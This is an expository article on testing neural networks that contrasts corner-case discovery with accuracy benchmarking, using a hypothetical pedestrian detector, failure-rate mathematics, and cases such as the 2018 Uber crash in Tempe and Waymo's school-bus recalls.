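# Corner-case discovery and accuracy benchmarking in the testing of neural networks

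## What test accuracy measures and what a corner case is

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Nobody writes down the rule the network uses to tell, say, a shirt from a coat, so developers judge it mostly by running it. One method, accuracy benchmarking, measures how often the network gives the right answer on a sample of inputs. The other, corner-case discovery, searches for inputs, usually rare ones, that the network gets wrong. The search produces a list of failures, which is hard to convert into an accuracy percentage or to derive from one.

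The difference matters most in safety-critical systems. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) defines these as systems whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. It lists aircraft, cars, medical devices and nuclear power plants as traditional examples.

### From labelled examples to an accuracy figure

Much of the research on testing concerns image classifiers. These networks take the brightness values of an image's pixels and return a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. To train one, developers collect correctly labeled images. A program then runs the network on these images repeatedly, adjusting the weights slightly each time so that the correct labels score higher.

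A network can fit its training images closely and still do badly on new ones, so developers keep some labelled images out of training and use them only for testing. Fashion-MNIST, which Berthier and colleagues use as a running example, consists of small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing from the retailer Zalando, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Many projects also hold back a separate validation set for comparing versions of a network before the final test.

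Test accuracy is the share of a fixed, labelled test set that a network labels correctly. A network that labels 9,200 of the 10,000 clothing pictures correctly has a test accuracy of 92%. This figure describes those 10,000 pictures without further assumptions, but using it to predict accuracy on new pictures requires some. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, describe the classical assumption in machine learning that the training and test data come from the same distribution and that the network will work under the conditions of its training. They add that real applications often violate this assumption, for example when the weather changes or the car has a different camera set-up.

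Software engineers call the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use its operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) breaks this down into which demands occur and how frequently. A list of conditions without probabilities is therefore not an operational profile. For example, the maker of an automated vehicle may specify an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds the vehicle is built for, but someone still has to assign probabilities to the conditions within it.

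A failure is an output that breaks a stated requirement for its input, such as a wrong label or, for a whole vehicle, a collision. The requirement has to be explicit because errors differ in weight. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, give the case of a network that reads traffic lights: labelling a red light green is a safety matter, and the opposite mistake only affects performance. The failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from the operational profile causes a failure. For a classifier whose only requirement is the right label, they write it as

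$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

where Op(x) is the probability density of input x in the operational profile, and I(x) is 1 if the network mislabels x and 0 if it does not. The integral adds up the failing inputs, each counted in proportion to how often it turns up.

Test accuracy estimates one minus this quantity only if the test set represents the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues warn that it may not. Developers normally collect training data with all categories well represented, because they want the network to do well on every category and often do not yet know the profile. A test set split off from the same data has the same balance, whatever the proportions of the categories in actual use.

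How much this can matter is visible in an evaluation that *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* cites, in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest the second, the expected accuracy would be about 87%. With the proportions reversed it would be about 59%. The model is the same in both cases. (The mixes in the evaluation itself were illustrative too; nobody had measured what real users ask.)

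### A pedestrian detector

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A car carries a camera, and a network decides whether each frame (a single image) shows a pedestrian on or beside the road ahead. A failure is a frame in which the network misses a pedestrian or reports one who is not there. The developers test the network on 10,000 frames drawn at random from the operational profile, which avoids the problem with balanced test sets. The network is right on 9,950 of them, a test accuracy of 99.5%.

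The figure is also fairly precise. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the usual large-sample interval for a small failure probability as p̂ ± z√(p̂/n), where p̂ is the observed share of failures, n is the number of randomly chosen test cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 50 failures in 10,000 frames, the margin is about ±0.14 percentage points.

The detector's one systematic fault is that it fails on every frame showing a person carrying a large board that hides their head and upper body. Such frames make up 1 in 10,000 of those the camera takes in use, so a test set of this size contains one on average, and quite possibly none.

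### Competing meanings of "corner case"

Most engineers would readily call the board-carriers a corner case, but they would not agree on why. In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) called the detection of corner cases an ill-defined problem because the term had no universally accepted definition. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) still found that definitions varied across the literature and often rested on particular examples.

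Some definitions of a corner case describe only the world, not the network. In driving research, a corner case is often an unusual road scene. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) lists changes in the sensor's picture or in general appearance, unusual objects, rare arrangements of a scene, and dangerous interactions between road users. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) surveys the related term "edge case", which many authors use interchangeably with "corner case". It adopts a definition of an edge case as a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention, where "rare" still means often enough to be a problem across a full fleet of vehicles. It also reports a proposal to separate the terms, in which an edge case has one extreme condition, such as very poor visibility, and a corner case is a rare combination of individually normal conditions,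 such as moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking all at once.

Lists of unusual scenes have a weakness, which is that a scene that is unusual for one system may be routine for another. Schmidt and colleagues point out that one earlier paper counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, yet the automated systems that BMW and Daimler had brought to market operated only in traffic jams.

Bolte and colleagues define a corner case in road scenes more narrowly, as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern automated driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the image, or a distant pedestrian who behaves erratically, is unpredictable but usually irrelevant to driving. A strange event is also not a corner case if the system can predict it, because the system can then act in time. Whether something is a corner case therefore depends on the system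 as well as the scene. Houben and colleagues later paraphrased this definition as an object detector failing to detect relevant objects. That is a different condition, because a detector can find a pedestrian in every frame while the system cannot predict where that person will step next.

Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as a new image, with its label, whose probability under the distribution of the training data is close to zero. They note that an input therefore stops being a corner case once developers add it to the training data. A corner case also need not be rare on the road. In their example, every rainy frame would be a corner case for a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes without bad weather. "Close to zero" needs interpretation, because almost any new photograph differs somewhere from every image in the collection. One of their methods therefore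 measures how far an image lies from the training images in a network's internal representation, so in practice what counts as a corner case also depends on the network.

Other definitions are based on the network's errors. Houben and colleagues use the broadest one, which counts any input that leads to unexpected or incorrect behaviour as a corner case, and they doubt that corner cases have to be rare. *Toward detecting and addressing corner cases in deep learning based medical image segmentation* likewise applies the term to the cases in which a model incorrectly outlines a structure in a scan.

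*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) uses a narrower definition, based on fuzzing, the automatic generation of many altered inputs. It takes test images that the network labels correctly, applies changes meant to be realistic, such as fog, rain, motion blur or different brightness, and counts an altered image as a corner case if the network then labels it incorrectly. The paper describes corner cases in general as rare inputs in low-probability regions of the input space, but its test does not measure rarity. For example, the network can mislabel an image with light fog even though such images are common.

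Another criterion for a corner case is disagreement between similar models, which the testing tool DeepXplore made familiar. Jaouen and Le Merrer (2018), in *zoNNscan*, ran three networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found 182 images on which the networks disagreed. Nobody needs to know the right label to apply this criterion, because if two networks give different answers, at least one is wrong. However, it misses images on which all three networks make the same mistake.

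Applied to the pedestrian detector, these definitions do not give one verdict:

| Definition | What decides it | Do the missed board-carriers count? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare or novel situation that needs design attention (Rahmani and colleagues) | The world and the size of the fleet | Yes |
| Relevant, well placed and unpredictable (Bolte and colleagues) | The scene and the system's predictions | Only near the car's path, and only if the system cannot predict them |
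| Near-zero probability in the training data (Schmidt and colleagues) | The training set | Only if the training set had almost none |
| Any wrong output (Houben and colleagues) | The network | Yes |
| Realistic change that flips a right answer (Vekariya and colleagues) | The network, the starting images and the permitted changes | Only if one of those changes can produce such a frame |
| Disagreement between models (Jaouen and Le Merrer) | The networks under comparison | Only if another detector finds the person |

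If the definition of a corner case depends only on the world, a collection of unusual scenes stays valid when developers replace the network, and different companies can share it. But the collection does not show whether a given network has trouble with those scenes. A definition that depends on the network does show this, though it goes out of date with each round of retraining. Houben and colleagues note that some corner cases are specific to the type or layout of a network, which limits how far a finding about one network applies to another.

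From here on, a corner case is an input or situation that is rare in use and on which the network fails or is likely to fail. Rarity depends on the operational profile, while failure depends on the network and its requirement. A frequent error is therefore not a corner case, even if it is serious, and neither is a rare scene that the detector handles properly. The definition includes "likely to fail" because testers often choose inputs they suspect will cause failures before running the network on them. Rahmani and colleagues observe that the threshold for "rare" varies with the system, its design domain, the regulations and the organisation's safety goals. For the detector, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 frames is adequate.

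### Adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs

Corner cases are often discussed alongside adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, to cause an error. For example, Jaouen and Le Merrer used a standard attack on a picture of a ship, and the network labelled the result a cat. The attack had a strength of 0.008 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

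They also compared adversarial examples with the 182 images on which their networks disagreed. For each image, they sampled random inputs from a small region around it and averaged the uncertainty of the network's scores, from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely uncertain). For the simplest of the three networks, the average was about 0.37 for ordinary test images, 0.69 for the disputed images and 0.90 for the adversarial examples. For a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, the averages were 0.24, 0.30 and 0.53. Both kinds of input tend to lie close to a decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, although the effect was slight for the disputed images in the recurrent network. The disputed images are unaltered handwritten digits, whereas the adversarial examples were moved towards the boundary by an algorithm.

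An adversarial example is always a failure, but it is a corner case only if something like it turns up in use. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that methods which ignore the operational profile are likely to spend their testing budget on adversarial examples that are unrealistic or very rare in operation. It proposes looking for "operational" ones, which have a relatively high chance of occurring. Houben and colleagues suggest that resistance to deliberate alterations may be more a question of security than of safety, whereas resistance to weather and sensor noise is plainly a safety question. If an attacker has access to the road or the camera, however, the attacker's inputs also belong to the operational profile. The fog and blur of Vekariya and colleagues belong to it even without an attacker, and they can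 change an image far more than an adversarial attack would.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data. Houben and colleagues give the example of a car that encounters a carnival or a cycling race, and they report that image classifiers often return wrong answers to such inputs with high confidence. Out-of-distribution inputs overlap heavily with corner cases, and almost completely under the definition of Schmidt and colleagues. But an input unlike the training data does not always cause a failure. A detector trained without snow may still find every pedestrian on a snowy morning, and such mornings are not rare in northern countries. Bolte and colleagues note that if the training data are not diverse enough, an input can be new to the model without being abnormal.

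A corner case can also fall within the training distribution. A pedestrian detector might miss people carrying boards. If the training set contained no such people, the missed frames are both out-of-distribution inputs and corner cases. If it contained sixty such people among a million frames, and the detector still did not learn to recognise them, the missed frames are only corner cases, and an alarm for unfamiliar inputs may not go off.

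## What an average leaves out when failures are rare and costly

The developers of the pedestrian detector have a test accuracy of 99.5% and a fault they do not know about. Whether their 10,000 test frames reveal it is largely a matter of luck. With board-carriers in 1 of every 10,000 frames, the probability that the test set contains none is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-1}\approx 0.37$$

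The probability of exactly one is also about 37%. The developers would then see a missed board-carrier among about fifty other errors, with nothing to indicate a systematic fault.

Suppose someone finds the fault and fixes it without changing anything else. The board-carriers form what software testers call a failure region, a set of failing inputs that one fix corrects together. Expected accuracy rises from 99.50% to 99.51%. The standard error of the original figure (its typical deviation from the true value) is about 0.07 percentage points, which is half the 95% margin of ±0.14 points and seven times the improvement. A test set would need about two million frames for 0.01 points to equal two standard errors. Running the old and new networks on the same frames removes most of this noise, since only the frames on which they differ matter. But 37% of test sets of the original size would contain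 no such frame, so the two networks would score the same on them.

The fault is less rare on the road than it sounds. A camera that takes 30 frames a second takes 108,000 an hour, and about 11 of those show someone carrying a board. If each such person stays in view for three seconds, or 90 frames, the car meets one about every eight hours of driving. A thousand such cars, each driven eight hours a day, would meet nearly a thousand of these people daily.

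### What a test without failures shows

Imagine now that a detector gets through n tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, and the tests are independent draws from the operational profile, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

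The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is almost exact when p is small. So the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were 3/n or more, a run without failures would happen at most 5% of the time.

For 10,000 frames the bound is 3 in 10,000, so even a perfect score is consistent with three faults that are each as common as the board-carriers. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the developers need 30,000 frames without a failure. If one frame fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 47,000 frames. The frames also have to be independent, and ninety consecutive frames of the same person are closer to one test than to ninety.

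*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is then worth deploying only if its chance of causing an accident is below 1 in 100 million per mile, and showing this by random testing takes at least 100 million miles. By the formula above, 100 million miles without an accident would give about 63% confidence that the car meets this standard, and 95% confidence would take about 300 million.

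A large fleet can cover such distances, but slowly. When the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, it noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. Another 200 million miles at that pace would take almost two years. The bound also holds only if the system stays the same throughout, and Waymo releases new software much more often than every two years.

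Testing in simulation costs less than driving, but rare failures are still hard to observe. Uesato and colleagues trained agents, which are programs that choose actions, to keep a simulated humanoid body standing. Training lasted 300,000 episodes, each a separate run from a random starting posture. The median agent then fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a tester needs about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the agent was trained on. The paper proposes concentrating the tests on starting conditions likely to cause failure and then correcting the estimate for that choice, a technique called importance sampling.

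### Errors of unequal cost

Test accuracy gives every error the same weight, whatever its consequences. Suppose version A of a pedestrian detector makes 50 errors in 10,000 frames, of which 5 are missed pedestrians and the rest false alarms, while version B makes 40 errors, of which 20 are misses. B has the higher accuracy, 99.6% against 99.5%. But if a miss does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, B's errors do about 3.7 times as much harm as A's (2,020 units against 545, counting each false alarm as one unit).

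The factor of one hundred has to come from a judgement, made outside the test, about how needless braking affects the traffic behind and how much harm an undetected pedestrian suffers. Weighting also helps only with errors that occur in the sample. In the 100-million-mile example, the value of deploying the car depends almost entirely on an event that a test of ordinary size does not contain.

False alarms are a real problem, but engineers who try to avoid them can delay the response to a real hazard. This happened in the crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the car's data.

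An Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 mph at night, with an operator in the driver's seat, as a woman pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It first classified her as a vehicle. Over the next three seconds it switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and then changed to "bicycle".

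The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. Without a history, it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, it treated her as travelling along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. Frame-by-frame accuracy does not measure how often a label changes, although here the changes caused much of the error in predicting her path.

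The system recognised that the pedestrian was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By the time the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, and it was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

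By a rough calculation from the braking limits that the NTSB gives, the car still had room to stop when the software first labelled the pedestrian a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. It was about 48 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop. The sensors had detected her long before that. The software failed in classification, then in prediction, because its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and finally in planning, because of a delay.

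The NTSB nevertheless named as the probable cause the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking built in by the car's manufacturer, Volvo. Even a thorough test of the classifier alone would have covered only one of the factors in the crash.

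### Groups that disappear in the mean

NTSB also gives traffic counts for the road in Tempe, which show how easily a high average can hide failures on a whole group. About 16,800 vehicles a day drove north on the road. At NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists over 24 hours. There were probably fewer pedestrians on an ordinary day, because the count coincided with a musical event nearby. A classifier that labelled every vehicle and cyclist correctly but labelled every pedestrian as a vehicle would be 99.6% accurate on a day's road users.

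A different average can expose this. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of models trained on tables of data, cautions that accuracy may be too insensitive when some classes are much rarer than others, and also reports the macro F1 score. The F1 score of a class combines the share of the class's members that the model finds with the share of the objects it assigns to the class that belong there. Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of these scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The Tempe classifier would score about 1 for vehicles, 1 for cyclists and 0 for pedestrians, which gives a macro F1 of about 0.67.

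Macro F1 would not reveal that the detector misses the board-carriers, however, because they have the same label as every other pedestrian. If they appear in one in a thousand pedestrian frames, missing them all lowers the share of pedestrian frames that the detector gets right by only 0.1 percentage points. They can be scored separately only if somebody has already thought of them as a group and labelled them.

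### Test data with the same gaps as the training data

The detector's test frames come from the operational profile, but most test sets come from the same collection as the training data, so anything missing or misleading in that collection affects both.

Colored MNIST is a deliberately simple version of the handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink gives a clue to the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses it to examine how methods do on their worst group of images. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first group, 80% in the second, and only 10% in the third, where the relation is reversed. A network that went by colour alone would have these same accuracies. The standard methods in the paper likewise had high accuracy on the first two groups and poor accuracy on the third.

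Developers who had only the first two groups and set aside part of each for testing would measure about 85% accuracy for the colour-reading network. The median over all three groups would be 80%, so reporting only the median would also hide the 10% result on the worst group.

More data of the same kind does not fix the problem. In the paper, adding a group in which the colour again agreed with the label, this time 70% of the time, left the worst result far from the median. The worst result came much closer when the added group had a reversed relation instead. Real shortcuts are seldom as simple as coloured ink, but the same problem applies to the detector. If the training and test frames all came from a district where nobody carries boards, testing on 100 million of them would not reveal the fault, and the 3/n bound would apply only to that district.

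### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two networks can also have nearly the same test accuracy but behave quite differently when conditions change. Vekariya and colleagues retrained image classifiers on corner cases that their fuzzer had generated. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by only 0.37 percentage points on average, and by at most 2.35. Accuracy on altered images not used in training rose by 77.5 points on average, and by 61.5 to 86.8 points across the four image collections.

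The old and new networks have almost the same scores on the ordinary test sets, but they perform very differently on images altered with fog or motion blur. Selection probably explains some of this gap, since the fuzzer searches for images that the old network gets wrong. Even so, the original test scores showed almost no sign of a large change in how the networks handled altered images.

Systems can differ in how often they fail, even under the same conditions, when failures are rare. Uesato and colleagues tested five agents that drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks, and counted any collision with a wall as a failure. The worst agent failed about once in 200 random episodes and the best about once in 2,700. Over 100 random episodes, the worst would have a 61% chance of no collisions and the best a 96% chance. A tester who ran 100 episodes on each of these two would quite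 likely see two perfect scores, although the worst agent crashes more than thirteen times as often as the best.

Something similar can happen when a company updates a system already on the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, covers 3,067 vehicles that could drive on after stopping or slowing for a school bus that still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The cars had detected the bus, so the fault was in prediction and planning. An older feature was meant to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After an August 2025 release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and moved off.

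Waymo knew of 12 police citations connected with this behaviour, issued between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove some 14 million miles in that period, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Failures this rare would barely change an average over all driving, though they were conspicuous around school buses. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo about a letter that cited 19 documented incidents in Austin, Texas. The 100 million miles Waymo had driven by July could not have revealed a fault that appeared only with the August release.

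Waymo updated the affected cars by 17 November, but the incidents continued, and at least one had a different cause. In preliminary findings, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a query to a remote assistant, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. (Five other vehicles passed the same bus.)

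NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update was adequate, because most of the violations happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

Later in November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for cars that could enter closed freeway lanes and one for how cars handle intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports both recalls, along with the company's claim that its system outperforms comparable human drivers and drastically reduces injury-causing crashes. The recalls do not contradict that claim, because a fleet can have a good average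 record and still handle certain rare situations badly.

### The case for accuracy benchmarks

With a fixed test set, two laboratories can run their networks on the same 10,000 images and compare the results directly. If they each searched for corner cases instead, and one found 40 and the other 400, the comparison would mean little, because one laboratory might have searched for longer or allowed heavier fog.

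Research on domain generalisation, which tries to train networks that work on data unlike their training data, showed the value of a common test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, observed that many published methods had used different datasets, network designs and ways of choosing the final model, so nobody could compare them fairly. They built a common test bed of seven datasets. When they carefully implemented ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training examples, it did as well on these datasets as the best specialised methods, which meant that years of reported progress had looked larger than it was.

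A fixed test set also prevents developers from picking the tests after learning where their network is weak, or stopping once the results look good. They can still choose which trained version to report, which is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a stated rule for making that choice.

The strongest evidence for benchmarks is that accuracy on ordinary test data often predicts accuracy under changed conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on pairs of test sets, one resembling the training data and one different from it. The test sets included photographs of everyday objects, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. Models that did better on the first of a pair generally did better on the second, and this held across network designs, training settings, amounts of training data and training times.

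If researchers plot each model's accuracy under changed conditions against its ordinary accuracy, the points lie close to a straight line. They usually judge the fit by R², the share of the variation in one accuracy that the line accounts for. Once they know the line for a particular change, they can use a new model's ordinary accuracy to predict its accuracy under that change.

For someone who only has to choose between networks, the order matters more than the exact values. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) compares rankings for 3,000 network designs on eight datasets that differ from the training data. It uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

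The relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under changed conditions has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can reverse, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under changed conditions. Noisy training data together with nuisance features, which are properties of the input that have no real bearing on the label, can be enough to cause this. The paper proves conditions under which a simple linear classifier must have a large error on changed data, and demonstrates the reversal on synthetic and real datasets. Most developers have imperfect labels, so they cannot rely on the relationship without checking it on data from the new conditions.

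Even a perfect correlation would help little with people carrying boards, because accuracy under changed conditions is also an average. Suppose the developers collect a second test set of 10,000 frames taken in heavy rain. If people carry boards as often in the rain as at other times, the new set will also contain one such frame on average and have a 37% chance of containing none.

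## Finding failures and measuring reliability as separate aims

A tester who suspects that the detector might fail on people carrying boards can photograph twenty of them and run the detector on the pictures, rather than wait for one to turn up in a random sample. If the detector fails on all twenty, the developers can start on a fix the same day. But these failures don't show how often the detector fails on the road, because the tester picked the pictures for their difficulty.

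Software engineers debated this trade-off long before they tested neural networks. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of testing. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile and waits for failures. In debug testing, which this report calls failure search, the tester chooses inputs that seem likely to cause failures. Only a small minority of companies relied on operational testing at the time. The Cleanroom development method, by contrast, largely did without failure search, which one critic said led to false confidence. Frankl and colleagues thought that neither side had the evidence to settle the matter.

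*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) applies the distinction to neural networks. It lists the usual reasons for searching for failures: software should be correct in every context, the operational profile is often unavailable, and the rare bugs in very reliable systems need to be found. The first reason is weaker for neural networks, since nobody expects a classifier to get every blurred photograph right, but the other two apply fully.

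### One failure region

Earlier theoretical comparisons of testing methods mostly used each method's probability of causing at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues instead asked how often the program would fail in use after the testers fixed everything their tests revealed.

Suppose a program has a single failure region. Its failure rate q is the probability that an input drawn from the operational profile falls in the region. Its detection rate d is the probability that one test of the search does. After T independent tests, the search has missed the region with probability (1 − d)ᵀ, and the program still fails at rate q. Otherwise the testers have fixed it and the failure rate is zero. The expected failure rate after testing is therefore

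$$E(\Theta)=q(1-d)^T$$

where Θ is the failure rate that remains. For operational testing, d equals q, because the tests and the inputs in use come from the same distribution. The expected failure rate is then q(1 − q)ᵀ, so with equal numbers of tests the search does better exactly when d is greater than q.

For the board-carriers, q is 1 in 10,000. Suppose a tester raises the chance that a test includes one to 1 in 100 by collecting frames near building sites and hardware shops. After 1,000 tests, the chance of having missed them is 90% for operational testing and about 0.004% for the search.

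The two kinds of test may differ in cost, however. If a budget buys either T_D search tests or T_R operational tests, the search does better, for small q and d, when d·T_D > q·T_R. In this example, the search keeps its advantage until a search test costs almost 100 times as much as an operational one.

### Many regions and the "debugger's nightmare"

A program with m separate failure regions has failure rates q₁ to q_m and detection rates d₁ to d_m. Each region adds its own failure rate to the total if the tests miss it and nothing if they hit it, so the expected contributions simply add up:

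$$E(\Theta_{\text{search}})=\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i(1-d_i)^T \qquad E(\Theta_{\text{operational}})=\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i(1-q_i)^T$$

If every dᵢ is greater than the corresponding qᵢ, the search does better after any number of tests. Frankl and colleagues suspect that testers who trust failure search usually believe something like this, and they call it a very strong assumption. When the assumption is false, whether the search does better depends on how well it finds the regions that matter.

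Another hypothetical detector has one common failure region, pedestrians at dusk, which causes failures in 1 in 1,000 frames, and 999 obscure regions, which each cause failures in 1 in 100 million. A search hits each region with probability 1 in 10,000 per test, so one test in ten produces a failure. If the developers fix every region the search finds, they will have fixed about 95 on average after 1,000 tests, but the expected failure rate will have fallen only from 10.1 to 9.1 per 10,000 frames. This is because the search misses the dusk region about nine times in ten, which leaves the detector almost as unreliable as before.

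Operational testing would probably find at most one region, but it has a 63% chance of finding the dusk region and leaves an expected failure rate of 3.8 per 10,000. Frankl and colleagues use the term "debugger's nightmare" for this kind of situation, in which debugging continues with apparent success but does no real good.

Evidence from ordinary software is a reason to take this seriously. Zhao and colleagues cite a 1984 paper in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* reporting that about a third of the bugs in some software systems would take 5,000 years of normal use to show up. To avoid wasting tests on such bugs, they planned to estimate the operational profile, start the search from inputs that are both common and likely to fail, retrain the network on the failures, and then measure its reliability to decide whether to continue. In the model, this raises detection rates for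 regions with high failure rates.

Most search tools are not judged by this standard. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) measures the share of starting images from which the search produces at least one failure, the time per failure, the number of different wrong classes, and how many of the network's units the tests activate. A tool could score well on all four in the dusk example, because none of them depends on how often an input occurs in use.

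A count of failures can also mislead because many failures may belong to one region. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways of choosing which inputs from a large unlabelled collection a person should label. They grouped the errors each method found into clusters of similar inputs and treated each cluster as one underlying fault. One method, DSA, picks inputs that are unusually far from the training data in the network's internal representation. For a simple classifier of film reviews, DSA's selections of 125 reviews contained 123 errors on average, but in only two clusters, while random selections contained 21 errors in four clusters. This result was not typical. Across all the classification tasks, DSA found about ten clusters on average and random selection about three.

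### An example with 20 regions

Operational testing can also find a failure sooner and still leave the less reliable program. Frankl and colleagues constructed an example with 20 failure regions. One large region has a failure rate of 0.001, and 19 small ones have 0.0001 each, for a total of 0.0029.

The search divides the possible inputs into 20 groups, with one failure region in each, and spends T/20 tests on each group. Each region's term in the sum therefore becomes qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^(T/20). A test hits the failure region with probability 0.05 in the large region's group and 0.00001 in each of the other groups.

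After 400 tests, the probability of having seen at least one failure is

$$1-(1-0.0029)^{400}\approx 0.69$$

for operational testing, and about 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64 for the search. But the small regions make up two thirds of the total failure rate, so the first failure in operational testing comes from one of them two times out of three, and fixing it removes just 0.0001. When the search finds a failure, it is almost always in the large region, and the fix removes 0.001. The search therefore leaves the lower expected failure rate:

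| Number of tests | Expected failure rate after operational testing | Expected failure rate after failure search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00290 | 0.00290 |
| 400 | 0.00250 | 0.00226 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |

By about 1,318 tests, both methods have probably removed the large region. Operational testing then finds the small ones, and about seven of them remain after 10,000 tests. The search has found almost none of them, because a given small region gets one test in 20, and each of those tests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it.

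Frankl and colleagues admit that this example is contrived and that the search's advantage is slight. They could easily construct opposite cases, in which the search finds more failures but operational testing leaves a much more reliable program. They conclude that judging by the number of failures found is more likely to mislead someone who uses failure search.

The best use of a search also depends on how long it can run. Suppose a tester can divide a total detection rate of 2% between two regions, the first with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the second with 1 in 10,000. Under Frankl and colleagues' condition for the best division, a tester with 100 tests should give the full 2% to the first region. With 1,000 tests, the best split is about 1.1% for the first region and 0.9% for the second, because that many tests will almost certainly find the first region even at the lower rate. The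 second region should never get the higher detection rate.

### The spread around the average

So far the comparison has been between expected values, but a developer has one system and usually a target to meet. In another example from Frankl and colleagues, one region has a failure rate of 0.01, five others have 0.001 each, and the target is a total of 0.01 or less. The testers have six tests, and to reach the target they must find either the large region or all five small ones.

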